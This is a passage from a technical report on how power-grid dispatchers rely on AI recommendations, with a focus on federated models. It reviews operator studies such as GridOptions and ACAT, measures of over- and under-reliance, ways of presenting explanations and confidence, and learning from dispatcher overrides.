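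Testing more people helps only partly. If eight dispatchers each reject 10 independent wrong recommendations, the group's average over-reliance rate is at most 3.7%, but one of the eight could still have a rate near 26%. Researchers can also collect cases faster by planting errors in a simulation, but if 30% of the recommendations are wrong, dispatchers will probably check more carefully than they would in a control room where almost all are right. In a federation, each training round can also change the model, so a utility may have only a few errors on record for the version it currently uses.

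### Measures of operator alignment

Operator alignment is how closely a model's proposals fit the dispatcher's goals and choices. The simplest measure is agreement, the share of cases in which the model and the dispatcher choose the same action. The dispatcher has to choose before seeing the model's proposal. Otherwise, a dispatcher who accepts every proposal would make any model look perfectly aligned.

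Some agreement also arises by chance. Suppose the model and the dispatcher each keep the default grid configuration on 90% of days and switch on the other 10%. If they chose independently of each other, they would still agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of days. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the most that was possible. For an observed agreement of 87%, it is

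$$\kappa = \frac{0.87 - 0.82}{1 - 0.82} \approx 0.28,$$

on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. An impressive 87% can therefore mean that the two rarely agree on the days that matter.

A second measure compares how the dispatcher and the model rank objectives. The switching tool of Groeneveld and colleagues has four objectives, which form six pairs. If the dispatcher and the model differ only on whether substation splits matter more than switching actions, they agree on five of the six pairs. Such a disagreement can help explain why a dispatcher keeps rejecting certain plans.

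The same ranking of objectives can still lead to different choices, because a ranking doesn't show how much of one objective is worth giving up for another. In the test by Westerbeck and colleagues, two extra substation splits reduced the remaining overload by only 13 MW. A dispatcher's choice could differ from a model's on whether to make those splits, even if both ranked reducing overloads above limiting splits.

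Fit with working practice has several parts. *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations* lists what a new control-room tool has to be judged on, including existing procedures, the extra workload while people adjust, the user's autonomy, situation awareness and grid performance. A TSO could measure part of this fit as the share of proposals that dispatchers would carry out without changes. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* suggests that a tool could prompt operators to say whether a proposal is consistent with their background knowledge, and alert them when it recommends an action they have not seen before. However, an unfamiliar action can be better than a familiar one, and a tool that only repeats established practice would never propose it.

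### When the dispatcher and the model share an error

Suppose the two parallel lines have a limit of 100 MW each, and a weather forecast that is too cool leads to a load forecast that puts their combined flow at 90 MW, when the true flow will be 110 MW. Using this load forecast, the model proposes keeping the default configuration. The dispatcher has already decided to keep it, based on the same forecast.

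| Measure | Result in this case |
|---|---|
| Agreement | Full: both chose the default configuration independently |
| Ranking of objectives | Identical: both put N-1 security first and fewer switching actions second |
| Fit with working practice | Very good: the plan is familiar, follows procedure and adds no work |
| State of the grid | Insecure: if one line failed, the other would carry 110 MW |

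All three measures show perfect alignment even though the decision is wrong. In a federation, the error can extend to several control rooms. If three utilities share a faulty forecast, their dispatchers may also agree with each other, so a phone call to a neighbouring control room would seem to confirm the plan.

Detecting an error caused by a wrong load forecast requires information that neither the dispatcher nor the model had. Experts who judged the decision from the same forecast would approve it too. Measured flows would reveal the error the next day. In a simulation, researchers know the true load from the start, so they can detect the error immediately if they let that load differ from the forecast on the screen.

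In *Human-Centric Contingency Analysis Metrics for Evaluating Operator Performance and Trust*, Anderson, Jefferson and colleagues (2023) developed outcome-based scores with penalties for the condition of the simulated grid and for the control actions taken. They use the scores to compare the operator alone, the AI tool alone and the two together. If the two together do no better than the tool alone, the operator's reviews are adding little, however well the operator and the tool agree.

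## What studies with control-room operators found

The two best-documented studies of AI-based tools for grid control rooms had nine participants in total, eight at TenneT and one at PNNL. Neither tool used federated learning. Experiments in simulated chemical plants had many more participants, but most were students and the task was not running a grid. There appears to be no published trial in which dispatchers used a federated model.

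### GridOptions at TenneT

*User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool for Power Grid Congestion* (Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues, 2025) describes an evaluation of GridOptions with all eight senior operators who used it. The researchers ran the sessions in TenneT's control room with one operator at a time. Each operator answered a questionnaire on trust and acceptance, then worked through 11 small tasks while the researchers noted who needed help.

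In a second round, three of the eight operators received a few broader tasks and decided for themselves how to do them. The researchers recorded the sessions, then asked the operators to rate the tool's usability and their own workload. The researchers had picked two of the three for their excellent first-round results, so that unfamiliarity with the tool would not affect the ratings. They included the third, who had done less well, as a check.

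| Measure | Score (0–100) | Operators |
|---|---|---|
| Task success | 90 | 8 |
| Trust | 69.2 | 8 |
| Usability | 91.7 | 3 |
| Workload | 0 | 3 |
| Match with the expected steps | 100 | 3 |
| Consistency between operators | 99.3 | 3 |

No operator failed any of the 11 tasks. Four completed them all without help, two asked only a question about the substation drawings, and two needed help more often.

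The trust score mostly reflects mild optimism about AI in general. The operators had little experience with AI tools and were neutral about relying on them, but thought AI could support their work. They disagreed about how much transparency they needed. They rated the tool's usability high on every point except how well it was integrated, which they gave 3 or 4 out of 5.

The workload score is hard to interpret because nobody did the same tasks without GridOptions. Three operators who knew the tool found it undemanding in a test session, which doesn't show that it reduces their workload on a difficult day. Viebahn and colleagues say that a more stressful situation might give different results.

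The reported standard deviations also look too small. The figure for task success is 6.1, but if four of the eight operators scored 100 and the average was 90, the other four averaged 80, which makes the standard deviation at least 10. The reported standard deviation of 2.0 for trust is therefore weak evidence that the operators largely agreed.

### The Joint Control Framework

The last two scores in the table come from the Joint Control Framework, a method for describing how people and machines share a task over time. An analyst breaks a recorded session into points at which someone perceives something, makes a decision or acts. Each point goes on a timeline and on one of six levels:

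| Level | Example in congestion management |
|---|---|
| Frames | Recognising the situation as congestion, not a voltage problem |
| Goals | Wanting a backup plan for tomorrow |
| Values | Weighing safety against efficiency |
| Generic | A substation plan that can be adapted and used again |
| Implementation | A specific sequence of actions, within the limits of the equipment |
| Physical | The location and status of a line or breaker |

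An operator using GridOptions starts at the top level by deciding to analyse the next day's congestion. Looking at the default strategy in the overview table is a perception at the generic level. Identifying the congested hours is a decision at the values level, and finding the overloaded lines is a perception at the physical level.

Viebahn and colleagues derived two new scores from such drawings. Design accuracy compares the operators' steps with those the designers expected. If operators kept opening the substation drawing before they had found any congestion, for example, the score would fall and the designers would have reason to look for a flaw in the screens. Consistency across users measures how similar the operators' sequences are. Each score is 100 minus a standard deviation around the common pattern.

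The operators deviated from that pattern only by sometimes skipping the substation drawing, which makes up the last two of the 20 steps. By a simple count, an operator who skipped both would match 90% of the steps. The scores of 100 and 99.3 suggest that operators rarely skipped them or that the calculation deducts less for skipped steps than a simple count would.

Both scores measure how operators work, but not whether they choose well. Three operators could go through all 20 steps in the expected order, overlook the same faulty forecast and still score 100 on both. The test included no faulty recommendation, so it could not reveal such a failure. The operators also made few mistakes, so the researchers learned little about how well the tool helps people recover from them.

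### ACAT: advice that the participant mostly ignored

PNNL's older experiment used an early prototype, the AI-Based Contingency Action Tool (ACAT), which recommended ways to restore N-1 security. An algorithm compared the grid's current state with known stable states and worked out a sequence of actions to reach one. A neural network trained on simulated cases then checked whether those actions would cause new violations. The recommendation appeared as text on a large monitor, and the participant could ignore it.

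Wenskovitch, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Operator Insights and Usability Evaluation of Machine Learning Assistance for Power Grid*, tested ACAT with one person because the pandemic had made operators hard to recruit. The participant was a research engineer who had worked for several utilities and had experience of real-time control-room operation. After a training session, he solved seven scenarios on a simulated 118-bus grid, each with and without ACAT, over three days. He never saw the same scenario twice in one day. *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations* gives the times:

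| Scenario | Difficulty | Without ACAT (seconds) | With ACAT (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| High voltage, north | Easy | 591 | 0 |
| High voltage, west | Easy | 462 | 103 |
| Line overloads, west | Easy | 417 | 630 |
| Transformer loss, south | Medium | 468 | 918 |
| Risk of voltage collapse, north | Medium | 605 | 721 |
| Voltage collapse, west | Medium | 289 | 148 |
| Possible blackout | Hard | 560 | 746 |

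The participant was slower with ACAT in four scenarios and faster in three, but learning distorts most of these comparisons. In three of the four slower cases, he used ACAT the first time he encountered the scenario, when he knew the grid less well. The zero means he solved the scenario from memory. He also repeated both high-voltage scenarios without ACAT and needed only about 190 seconds for each, so practice probably explains much of the improvement there.

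Two results go against the learning effect. In the western voltage collapse, the participant used ACAT first and was still faster with it. He found a plan that removed all violations in a test copy of the grid, but left out one switching action when he carried it out, confident he didn't need it. The remaining violations brought a penalty of 79, compared with 46 without ACAT. In the southern scenario, he used ACAT on his second encounter and took almost twice as long, partly because he made more checks. However, the penalty for his actions fell from 369 to 182, meaning he changed the grid much less. With one trial of each kind, either difference could be due to chance.

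Over all the scenarios, Wenskovitch and colleagues found no significant difference in speed with and without ACAT. Which condition was faster on average depends on the runs included. Excluding the repeat runs, the average time was 485 seconds without ACAT and 467 with it. Excluding the scenario an operator solved from memory, it was 467 seconds without ACAT and 544 with it.

### Why he ignored it, and whether he was right

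The participant said interpreting ACAT's advice took longer than solving the problem himself. ACAT identified locations by bus number, while operators know substations by name, so he had to translate every recommendation before he could use it. It also too often recommended load shedding, which operators consider a last resort, and did not suggest switching lines or starting idle power plants.

His trust in ACAT was low. In five of the seven scenarios, his average ratings for it were 1.7 to 2.3 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.0 to 3.3 for the written operating procedures. He gave one of the lowest ratings, 1.9, to the statement that he understood how ACAT would help with his decisions. He also felt he had not used it enough to judge its reliability. Wenskovitch and colleagues concluded that greater transparency might not be enough to build trust and that the recommendations themselves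 should improve.

The researchers did not classify each recommendation as right or wrong, so it is unclear how much of this was under-reliance. The participant handled every scenario without shedding load, so at least some of his rejections were probably sensible. Because he often ignored ACAT, the comparison is also weak evidence of how well he would have done by following it.

His ratings did not always match the objective data. He gave his own performance the highest mark in every scenario, although violations remained in three of them. His questionnaire answers showed hardly any difference in workload with and without ACAT. However, his heart-rate variability suggested a higher load with ACAT in three of the six scenarios the researchers could analyse, and a lower load in one.

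Wenskovitch and colleagues planned a larger study with several engineers, but it is unclear whether they carried it out. The outcome-based scores that Anderson and colleagues at the same laboratory published in 2023 would suit such a study.

### Alarms and procedures in a simulated chemical plant

The next three papers, from overlapping research teams, describe studies that used a simulated formaldehyde plant rather than a power grid. Participants had to respond to alarms and correct pressures and temperatures. Like dispatchers, they had limited time and many signals to sort through, but they did not have to follow an N-1 rule or coordinate with neighbouring control rooms.

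Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios For Advanced Automation In Process Safety*, described an experiment with 92 participants, mainly master's students in chemical engineering and a few university staff. Each had an hour of training and then an hour for three faults of increasing difficulty. The researchers divided them into four groups:

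| Group | Alarms | Procedures | AI suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Not prioritised | On paper | No |
| 2 | Prioritised | On paper | No |
| 3 | Prioritised | On screen | No |
| 4 | Prioritised | On screen | Yes |

Each group differed from the one before in a single feature, so comparing groups 1 and 2, for example, shows the effect of prioritising alarms. Group 1 reacted more slowly than the others, acknowledged more alarms and opened more screens than necessary. Its members sometimes followed the wrong procedure because they could not tell which alarm was critical.

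Many participants in group 4 preferred the on-screen procedures to the AI's suggestions, and some used the AI only when they had no time to follow a procedure properly. Others tried to follow both at once, thought they conflicted, and stopped using the AI. Some did not notice a suggestion at first, and some skipped crucial steps in a suggestion. Amazu and colleagues present these as observations and do not say how many people behaved in each way.

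Alarm priorities did not solve every problem either. In the hardest scenario, a supervisor told participants to concentrate on the reactor alarm, but with many other alarms active, nobody focused on it alone. One participant pressed the emergency shutdown button while trying to close a window, because both buttons were blue. A dispatcher using a badly designed screen could make the same kind of mistake even if the model were well designed.

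### Better performance, but perhaps less awareness

*Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making* (Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues, 2024) found that AI support could improve performance and reduce workload in a simulated control room. It also warned that operators who relied too much on the system might lose situation awareness.

*Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024) is a detailed comparison that apparently used groups 3 and 4 of the same experiment. It gives the total as 47 participants, although its group sizes of 23 and 25 add up to 48. The AI first identified the fault using a cause-and-effect model that experts had built. A second model, trained by reinforcement learning, then calculated the exact setting for a valve or controller. The screen showed this setting only if it lay within the range that the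 expert-built model gave as suitable, and otherwise showed the range.

Participants with AI support reacted faster, recovered the plant sooner and had fewer alarms. They also kept closer to the prescribed settings and reported less workload. But the plant ended up in about the same condition in both groups, and the overall performance score was higher without AI. When many alarms arrived at once, participants with AI support found it hard to recover the plant and follow the suggested settings precisely.

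The paper's abstract reports that awareness increased with AI, but its results show lower awareness scores. Some of the difference in scores may come from the questions asked during the scenarios, which were one measure of awareness. Amazu and colleagues report that participants without AI had to say which alarm to check first and why, while those with AI had to say what the AI's suggestion was about. The AI group also got its first question as early as the second minute, while many other participants got theirs around the sixth.

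Operators who use AI could still plausibly lose awareness. Eye tracking showed that participants with AI looked more at its suggestions than at the procedures, and someone who goes straight to a recommended setting has less reason to work out what caused the alarm. The same could happen to a dispatcher who accepts a switching plan without looking at the flows. A test of this should use the same questions about the state of the grid for all groups.

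The AI's settings were also designed to be close to optimal, so following them was nearly always right. As with GridOptions, the experiment therefore could not show what happens when the advice is wrong. ACAT's recommendations did have serious weaknesses, but only one person tested them.

### Trust and reaction time

Participants who said they trusted the AI more also reacted faster and had lower pulse rates. Abbas and colleagues suggest that trust was associated with a more relaxed response. These are correlations, so they do not show that trust made anyone faster.

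The researchers asked about trust after all three scenarios, so reacting quickly and doing well may have led participants to trust the AI more, rather than the reverse. General skill could also explain both the faster reactions and the higher trust. To test whether trust affects speed, researchers could give randomly chosen participants more experience of the AI being right before the scenarios begin, then compare the groups' reaction times.

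Some of the correlations may also be accidental. Abbas and colleagues compared dozens of measures and picked out correlations stronger than 0.4. In a group of 25 people, the correlation between two unrelated measures exceeds this threshold about 5% of the time. Thirty measures form 435 pairs, so even if none of them were related, about 20 pairs would exceed the threshold by chance.

Such correlations can be misleading. The AI group as a whole had lower awareness scores than the group without AI, but within the AI group, participants who acknowledged more suggestions had better scores. Someone who saw only the second result might conclude that following the AI improves awareness.

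Fast reactions aren't always desirable, because a dispatcher who accepts a plan within seconds hasn't had time to check it in a simulator.

### Recent grid trials and AI4REALNET

AI4REALNET, whose partners include RTE and TenneT, is the most likely source of new evidence on dispatchers. According to CORDIS, the project plans to validate its methods in six use cases across power grids, railways and air traffic. It had defined its tests for trust and workload by September 2025, but the CORDIS summary of the period up to then contains no results from operators.

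In the February 2026 presentation *AINETUS*, Bessa (2026) said the project would combine its software components on a virtual machine at RTE in April. The project runs until March 2027. No results from trials with grid operators have turned up so far, though trials may be under way or their results awaiting publication.

The project has built software that simulates failures and cyberattacks to test how robust its AI is. Having operators work with the AI during these simulations could fill an important gap by showing whether they notice when its advice becomes unreliable, which tests of the AI alone would not show.

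TenneT's work on a successor to GridOptions has not filled the gap either, because Koster and colleagues published no trial of their designs.

### What carries over to a federated model

Interface problems should largely carry over to federated models, because they do not depend on how the model was trained. A dispatcher would struggle with bus numbers in a federated model's recommendation just as ACAT's participant did. The problem might be worse, since utilities that train a model together need a common data format, and its labels may not match the names used in each control room. Someone would have to translate the labels before they appear on the screen.

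In the chemical plant study, some participants abandoned the AI altogether when its suggestions conflicted with procedures. Dispatchers could face a similar conflict if a screen shows a shared forecast of 100 MW of extra load next to a local forecast of 40 MW. The disagreement can reveal a real problem, but it may also lead some dispatchers to abandon the shared model. They would need to know in advance when to prefer each forecast.

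The scores for GridOptions and ACAT can't predict how much dispatchers would trust a model trained partly on other companies' records. GridOptions' trust score of 69.2 describes eight people's attitudes, measured in connection with a tool whose first version contained no machine learning. The low ratings for ACAT came from one person's experience with a weak prototype.

Federated models may also make a different pattern of mistakes. At the smallest utility in the averaging example, the shared model overestimates the extra load on every hot day. Dispatchers might notice this more easily than random errors because the errors always go in the same direction. Or they might forget the pattern if they see only a few hot days a year. None of the studies with operators tested either possibility.

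Frequent updates would make it harder for dispatchers to learn from experience how reliable a model is. ACAT's participant felt that he had too little exposure to the tool to judge it. Suppose a federation updates its model every week, a dispatcher sees 20 recommendations a day, and 0.6% of them are wrong. The dispatcher would see 140 recommendations from each version and, if errors are independent, would have a 43% chance of seeing no wrong ones. A week without errors would therefore be weak evidence that the current version is reliable, and even weaker evidence about the next one.

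Tests of federated explanations cannot fill these gaps, because no operators took part in them.

A trial combining the two bodies of research would have to separate the effect of knowing that a model is federated from the effect of its errors. Researchers could show two groups of dispatchers identical forecasts but tell only one group that other utilities' data helped produce them. Any difference in reliance would come from that information. In a second comparison, both groups would get the same description of the model, but one would see random errors and the other forecasts that are too high on every hot day. This would show whether dispatchers notice a regional error, provided the trial included enough wrong forecasts to measure over-reliance.

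## Correcting over- and under-reliance, and learning from overrides

Reliance calibration means matching dispatchers' reliance on the model to how often it is right. A TSO can try to do this by changing what dispatchers see, when they see it and how they train. It can also try to improve the model by using dispatchers' overrides as training data.

The experiments on reliance described here tested people with non-federated AI, and none involved dispatchers. Several used lay participants recruited online. The experiments on wrong training labels used federated models but did not involve operators.

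### Whether explanations reduce over-reliance

Explaining a recommendation is an obvious way to help someone spot when it is wrong. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) tested this with 240 lay participants, who judged whether used cars were overpriced. An AI assessed each car from photographs and technical data, and its overall verdict was right 75% of the time. Some participants saw only this verdict. Others also saw a written explanation, the separate verdicts from the photographs and the data, or both.

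| Display | Correct advice rejected (per 100 decisions) | Wrong advice followed (per 100 decisions) | Right decisions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall verdict only | 24.2 | 14.1 | 61.8 |
| With separate verdicts | 20.9 | 15.9 | 63.1 |
| With explanation | 21.1 | 15.0 | 63.9 |
| With both | 17.0 | 16.1 | 66.9 |

Across both kinds of display, explanations raised the share of correct advice that participants followed from 69.9% to 74.6%. The share of wrong advice they overrode was 40.0% without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Participants made more correct decisions because they accepted more advice and the AI was usually right, not because they got better at spotting its errors. Someone who accepted all the advice would have scored 75%, more than any of the four groups did.

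A display that improves accuracy could still make a grid less secure, because accepting a bad plan does much more harm than rejecting a good one. Compared with the verdict alone, the fullest display prevented 7.2 mistaken rejections per 100 decisions but added 2.0 accepted errors. With the earlier weights of 5 for rejecting a good plan and 50 for accepting a bad one, it would prevent 36 points of harm and add 100.

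Participants who saw the separate verdicts agree were more likely to follow the advice, although the AI was no more accurate in those cases. Seeing them disagree did not change decisions. Dispatchers might likewise take agreement as proof and ignore disagreement when a screen shows a shared and a local load forecast side by side. Mishra and colleagues suggest showing separate verdicts only when they conflict, and stating what the conflict means for the system's reliability.

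Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, found that the effect of explanations depends on the task. Groups of 20 people solved general reasoning puzzles with an AI that was right on six out of ten. On visual pattern puzzles, those who saw AI-written explanations accepted 84.2% of the correct answers but corrected only 16.2% of the wrong ones. On logic questions from a law-school admission test, they accepted 89.2% and corrected 47.5%, while people who saw only the AI's answer accepted 62.5% and corrected 27.5%. The paper gives identical test statistics for error correction and overall accuracy on the logic questions, so one of the two may be a copying error.

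The difference may come from how hard the explanations were to check. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the advice took less effort than solving the task. A reader can test a logical argument line by line, but has to go back to the puzzle to check a description of a visual pattern. A dispatcher would find a simulated switching plan easier to check than an attribution.

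More detailed explanations do not necessarily help people judge an AI's answers. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes experiments with 301 participants in which longer explanations made people more confident in the AI's answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

### Showing confidence, or only the evidence

Earlier research reviewed in *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) found that showing a model's confidence can bring people's trust closer to its actual performance, but does not by itself improve decisions. Cohen and colleagues' results are consistent with this. On the visual puzzles, participants who saw the AI's probabilities corrected 37.5% of its errors, more than any other group, but the differences between groups were not statistically significant. On the logic questions, participants who saw the probabilities got 47.0% right, compared with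 48.5% for those who saw only the AI's answer.

An alternative is to show the evidence without a verdict. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) reports ten experiments in which people checked facts with an AI assistant. They over-relied on it when they saw its verdicts and confidence scores, but not when they saw only search results and selected evidence. The GridOptions tables take a similar approach.

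Showing a model's best guess may be least useful when the model defers to the dispatcher. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested AI assistance on 122 questions where the model had low confidence. One form of assistance raised people's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points on the questions the model got right, but brought no significant gain on the 76 it got wrong.

### Asking for the dispatcher's judgement first

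A system can withhold its recommendation until the dispatcher has entered a choice. This is a form of cognitive forcing, a design that interrupts automatic acceptance. *AI Watchdog* reports that, in one-off decisions, cognitive forcing has reduced over-reliance more reliably than explanations have. But it also cites a 373-participant study of psychiatric risk assessment in which three such measures failed to reduce bias from the AI's recommendations. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) reports that the most effective versions also tend to frustrate users.

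Committing to an answer may also make people reject good advice. In another experiment by Cohen and colleagues, 27 participants solved visual puzzles before seeing the AI's answer. Seeing it raised their accuracy only from 37.0% to 49.8%, although the screen showed that the AI had been right about 76% of the time in the past. The more confident they were in their own answer, the less likely they were to switch to a conflicting one. No comparison group saw the AI's answer immediately, so it is unclear whether committing first caused this reluctance to switch. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* cites a study of 249 people in which those who overestimated their own ability tended to under-rely on AI.

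Dispatchers also need time to form a judgement. In the earlier example of a line that can carry an overload for 15 minutes, the existing steps took 13, so the dispatcher would have two minutes at most. Day-ahead decisions allow more time, so a TSO could ask for the dispatcher's choice before showing the model's output in a random sample of those cases. This would also provide the independent choices needed to measure agreement.

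### Feedback on past accuracy

People can learn to correct for an overconfident model if they find out whether its answers were right. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) showed 200 lay participants an AI's answers and its confidence in them. The participants judged whether each answer was right and got immediate feedback. With an overconfident AI, they judged 55% of answers correctly in the first ten of 50 trials and 87% in the last ten.

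The researchers describe this learning with the equation

$$\log\frac{v}{1-v} = b + w \,\log\frac{c}{1-c},$$

where $c$ is the AI's stated confidence, $v$ is how likely the person thinks it is to be right, $b$ is the person's basic trust and $w$ is their sensitivity to the stated confidence. With $b = 0$ and $w = 1$, the person takes the confidence at face value. If experience lowers $b$ to −1, the person treats a stated 90% as 77% and a stated 98% as 95%. In the model, a wrong answer that the person expected to be right changes $b$ more than one they already doubted.

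In one group, the AI was usually wrong when it was confident, and 44% of the people failed to learn this. Something similar could happen in a federation, where the shared model might be most confident on hot days, because other utilities have recorded many of them, but least accurate on those days at the smallest utility.

Dispatchers would also learn much more slowly. The AI in the experiment was wrong half the time, so participants saw about 25 errors in a few minutes. At the earlier rate of 20 recommendations a day, with 0.6% of them wrong, a dispatcher would need about seven months to see that many.

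### Simulator training with planted errors

Dispatchers can encounter AI errors faster in a simulator. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends training people who oversee AI on cases where it is known to be wrong, and protecting their careers when they override it. This is advice rather than an experimental result, and I found no controlled trial of such training with dispatchers.

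One risk is that trainees simply learn to reject more. Suppose a session has 20 recommendations, six of them with planted errors:

| | Wrong ones accepted | Right ones rejected | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5 of 6 | 1 of 14 | 14 of 20 |
| After training | 2 of 6 | 7 of 14 | 11 of 20 |

Over-reliance falls from 83% to 33%, but the trainee makes fewer correct decisions. The session should therefore include correct recommendations that look surprising, and trainers should score both over-reliance and under-reliance. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) summarises an experiment with 400 people that found a similar problem when it tested three changes to how an AI presented its advice. All three reduced over-reliance in some set-ups, but people generally did not get better at judging when to rely on the AI.

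Professional experience may help only partly. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), tutors and lay participants judged tutoring decisions. When they saw the AI's verdict without an explanation, tutors answered incorrectly on 66.0% of the questions the AI got wrong, compared with 75.5% for lay participants.

### From an override to a shared update

Overrides could help to correct the model as well. Take the earlier case in which the dispatcher at the smallest utility replaces the shared forecast of 100 MW with 40 MW. The correction could reach the shared model like this:

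1. **Log entry:** The system records both values, the model version, the weather forecast and the state of the grid.
2. **Stated reason:** The dispatcher notes that the region has little air conditioning.
3. **Checked label:** The next day, an engineer compares both values with the measured load. If the extra load was 44 MW, the correct training label is 44, not 40.
4. **Local retraining:** The utility trains its copy of the model on the checked record.
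5. **Shared update:** The utility sends the changed parameters to the aggregator, which averages them with the other clients' parameters.

The utility would have had the measured load even without the override. The override adds the operator's reason and alerts engineers to a problem they might otherwise have missed.

Learning from rejected actions is harder. Singh, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Disagreement*, propose a way to do this in medicine. They work at a company, Altitude, and have not yet published a validation of the method. They distinguish five reasons for an override, each of which calls for a different response. Adapted to a control room, these might be:

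| Reason | Example | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| Missing information | A maintenance crew is at the substation | The model's inputs |
| Different judgement | The dispatcher thinks the plan leaves too little margin | The model's ranking of actions |
| Practical obstacle | The dispatcher has no time to carry out the plan | Nothing: leave the case out of training |
| Local rule | A switching procedure forbids the action | The rules the model has to follow |
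| Lack of experience | The dispatcher has never split this substation | The dispatcher's training |

Ignoring these differences can make a model worse. Singh and colleagues give the example of 35 out of 50 doctors who reject a suitable drug because they are unsure how to start the treatment. A model that treated these overrides as evidence that the drug was unsuitable would stop recommending it, which the researchers call suppression bias. Similarly, a grid tool might stop proposing useful substation splits because dispatchers rarely carry them out.

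Asking for the reason for an override helps, but dispatchers may choose the first item on a menu or be reluctant to admit inexperience. Acceptances are also ambiguous. If a doctor accepts 95% of all recommendations, each acceptance is little evidence that the recommendation was good.

### Why an override is an ambiguous label

An override can mean that the model was wrong, that the dispatcher was wrong, or that the dispatcher had information the model lacked. In the used-car experiment, participants overrode 30.5% of the advice. Overrides of correct advice accounted for 20.8 percentage points and overrides of wrong advice for 9.7, so about two thirds of the overrides would have been false corrections.

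Dispatchers would probably do better, but a more accurate model makes the problem worse. If the model is right in a share $p$ of cases, the share of overrides that point to a real error is

$$\frac{(1-p)(1-o)}{(1-p)(1-o) + p\,u},$$

where $o$ is the over-reliance rate and $u$ the under-reliance rate. Dispatcher B in the earlier example had rates of 20% and 5.6%. With a model that is right 90% of the time, 62% of B's overrides point to a real error. If the model were right 99.4% of the time and B's rates stayed the same, only 8% would. B would probably reject less from a better model, but engineers still could not assume that an override is a correction.

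Wrong labels can seriously damage a federation's shared model. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *FNBench*, trained image classifiers with 100 simulated clients, each with a share of wrong labels between zero and a set maximum. In one test, raising that maximum from 40% to 80% reduced the shared model's F-score from 73.4 to 54.2 out of 100. Krum, the defence that picks a single typical update, scored only 34.1 even with the 40% maximum. The researchers note that privacy concerns prevent the server from easily checking the quality of each client's labels.

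Automatic filters can also remove good corrections, just as defences against corrupted clients can exclude an honest region. Many filters assume that an example is mislabelled if the model predicts it badly. Wen, Yang and colleagues (2026) explain in *FedRG* that such filters can discard examples that are rare but correct. A utility should therefore check its corrections against measured loads, not the shared model.

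### Replaying the rejected action

If a dispatcher rejects a proposed action, nobody observes what effect it would have had. Engineers can estimate this afterwards by replaying the case in a simulator. They enter the measured loads and generation, undo the dispatcher's action, apply the rejected one and repeat the N-1 calculation. They can also compare other results, such as the spare capacity on the lines and the number of changes to the grid's configuration, both of which *RL2Grid* (2025) uses to evaluate AI agents in simulated grids.

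Suppose a tool proposes leaving two parallel lines as they are, each with a limit of 100 MW. The dispatcher instead orders redispatch that reduces their combined flow by 20 MW, and the measured combined flow is 85 MW. Without the redispatch it would have been 105 MW, so losing one line would have overloaded the other by 5 MW. The override seems to have been right. But if that estimate could be off by 10 MW, the flow might have been anywhere from 95 to 115 MW, and the dispatcher cannot tell from the replay whether the override prevented a possible overload.

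Such uncertainty is normal because, as *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents* (2025) notes, data from real grids are often missing or wrong. The simulation may also leave out the dispatcher's reason for rejecting the plan, such as a slow switch or a stability problem. If the dispatcher had accepted the plan, people in this and neighbouring control rooms might have acted differently later. The longer the replay runs, the more its result depends on guesses about what they would have done.

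Engineers should also replay a random sample of accepted recommendations. If they check only the rejected ones, the model never learns from errors that dispatchers missed.

### How averaging dilutes a correction

Even a correct, carefully checked override may barely change the shared model. Suppose the shared coefficient is 25 MW per degree, and one utility, with 10% of the weight, corrects it to 10. If the other utilities stay at 25, the new shared value is

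$$0.1 \cdot 10 + 0.9 \cdot 25 = 23.5 \text{ MW per degree.}$$

On a day 4 degrees hotter than normal, the shared model now forecasts 94 MW of extra load instead of 100. The utility's own records imply 40 MW, so the forecast is still 54 MW too high. A dispatcher who documented the error might well conclude that reporting it was pointless.

The correction also makes forecasts worse for the other utilities. Those whose load does rise by 25 MW per degree now get forecasts 6 MW too low. Giving the small utility half of the weight would lower the shared coefficient to 17.5 MW per degree, but its own forecast would still be 30 MW too high and the others' would be 30 MW too low, because no single coefficient fits all of these regions.

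### Personalised federated learning

Personalised federated learning gives each client its own model while still using what the others have learned. In one common version, client $i$ chooses its parameters $w_i$ to minimise

$$F_i(w_i) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\,\lVert w_i - w \rVert^2,$$

where $F_i$ is the error on the client's own records, $w$ is the shared model and $\lambda$ controls how strongly the shared model pulls on the local one. At $\lambda = 0$ the client uses only its own records, and at very high values it adopts the shared model.

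In the example, the local records support a coefficient of 10 MW per degree, and the shared coefficient is 23.5. If the local error is half the squared distance from 10, the best local coefficient is $(10 + 23.5\lambda)/(1 + \lambda)$.

This lets the utility use its correction in full, but it may lose knowledge it needs. Suppose that in a long heatwave, unlike anything in its records, the utility's load rises by 20 MW per degree because people turn on air conditioners they rarely use. The table shows the forecast errors on an ordinary hot day and in the heatwave, both 4 degrees above normal:

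| Strength of the pull ($\lambda$) | Coefficient (MW per degree) | Error on an ordinary hot day (MW) | Error in the heatwave (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (local only) | 10 | 0 | −40 |
| 1 | 16.75 | +27 | −13 |
| 4 | 20.8 | +43 | +3 |
| Shared model | 23.5 | +54 | +14 |

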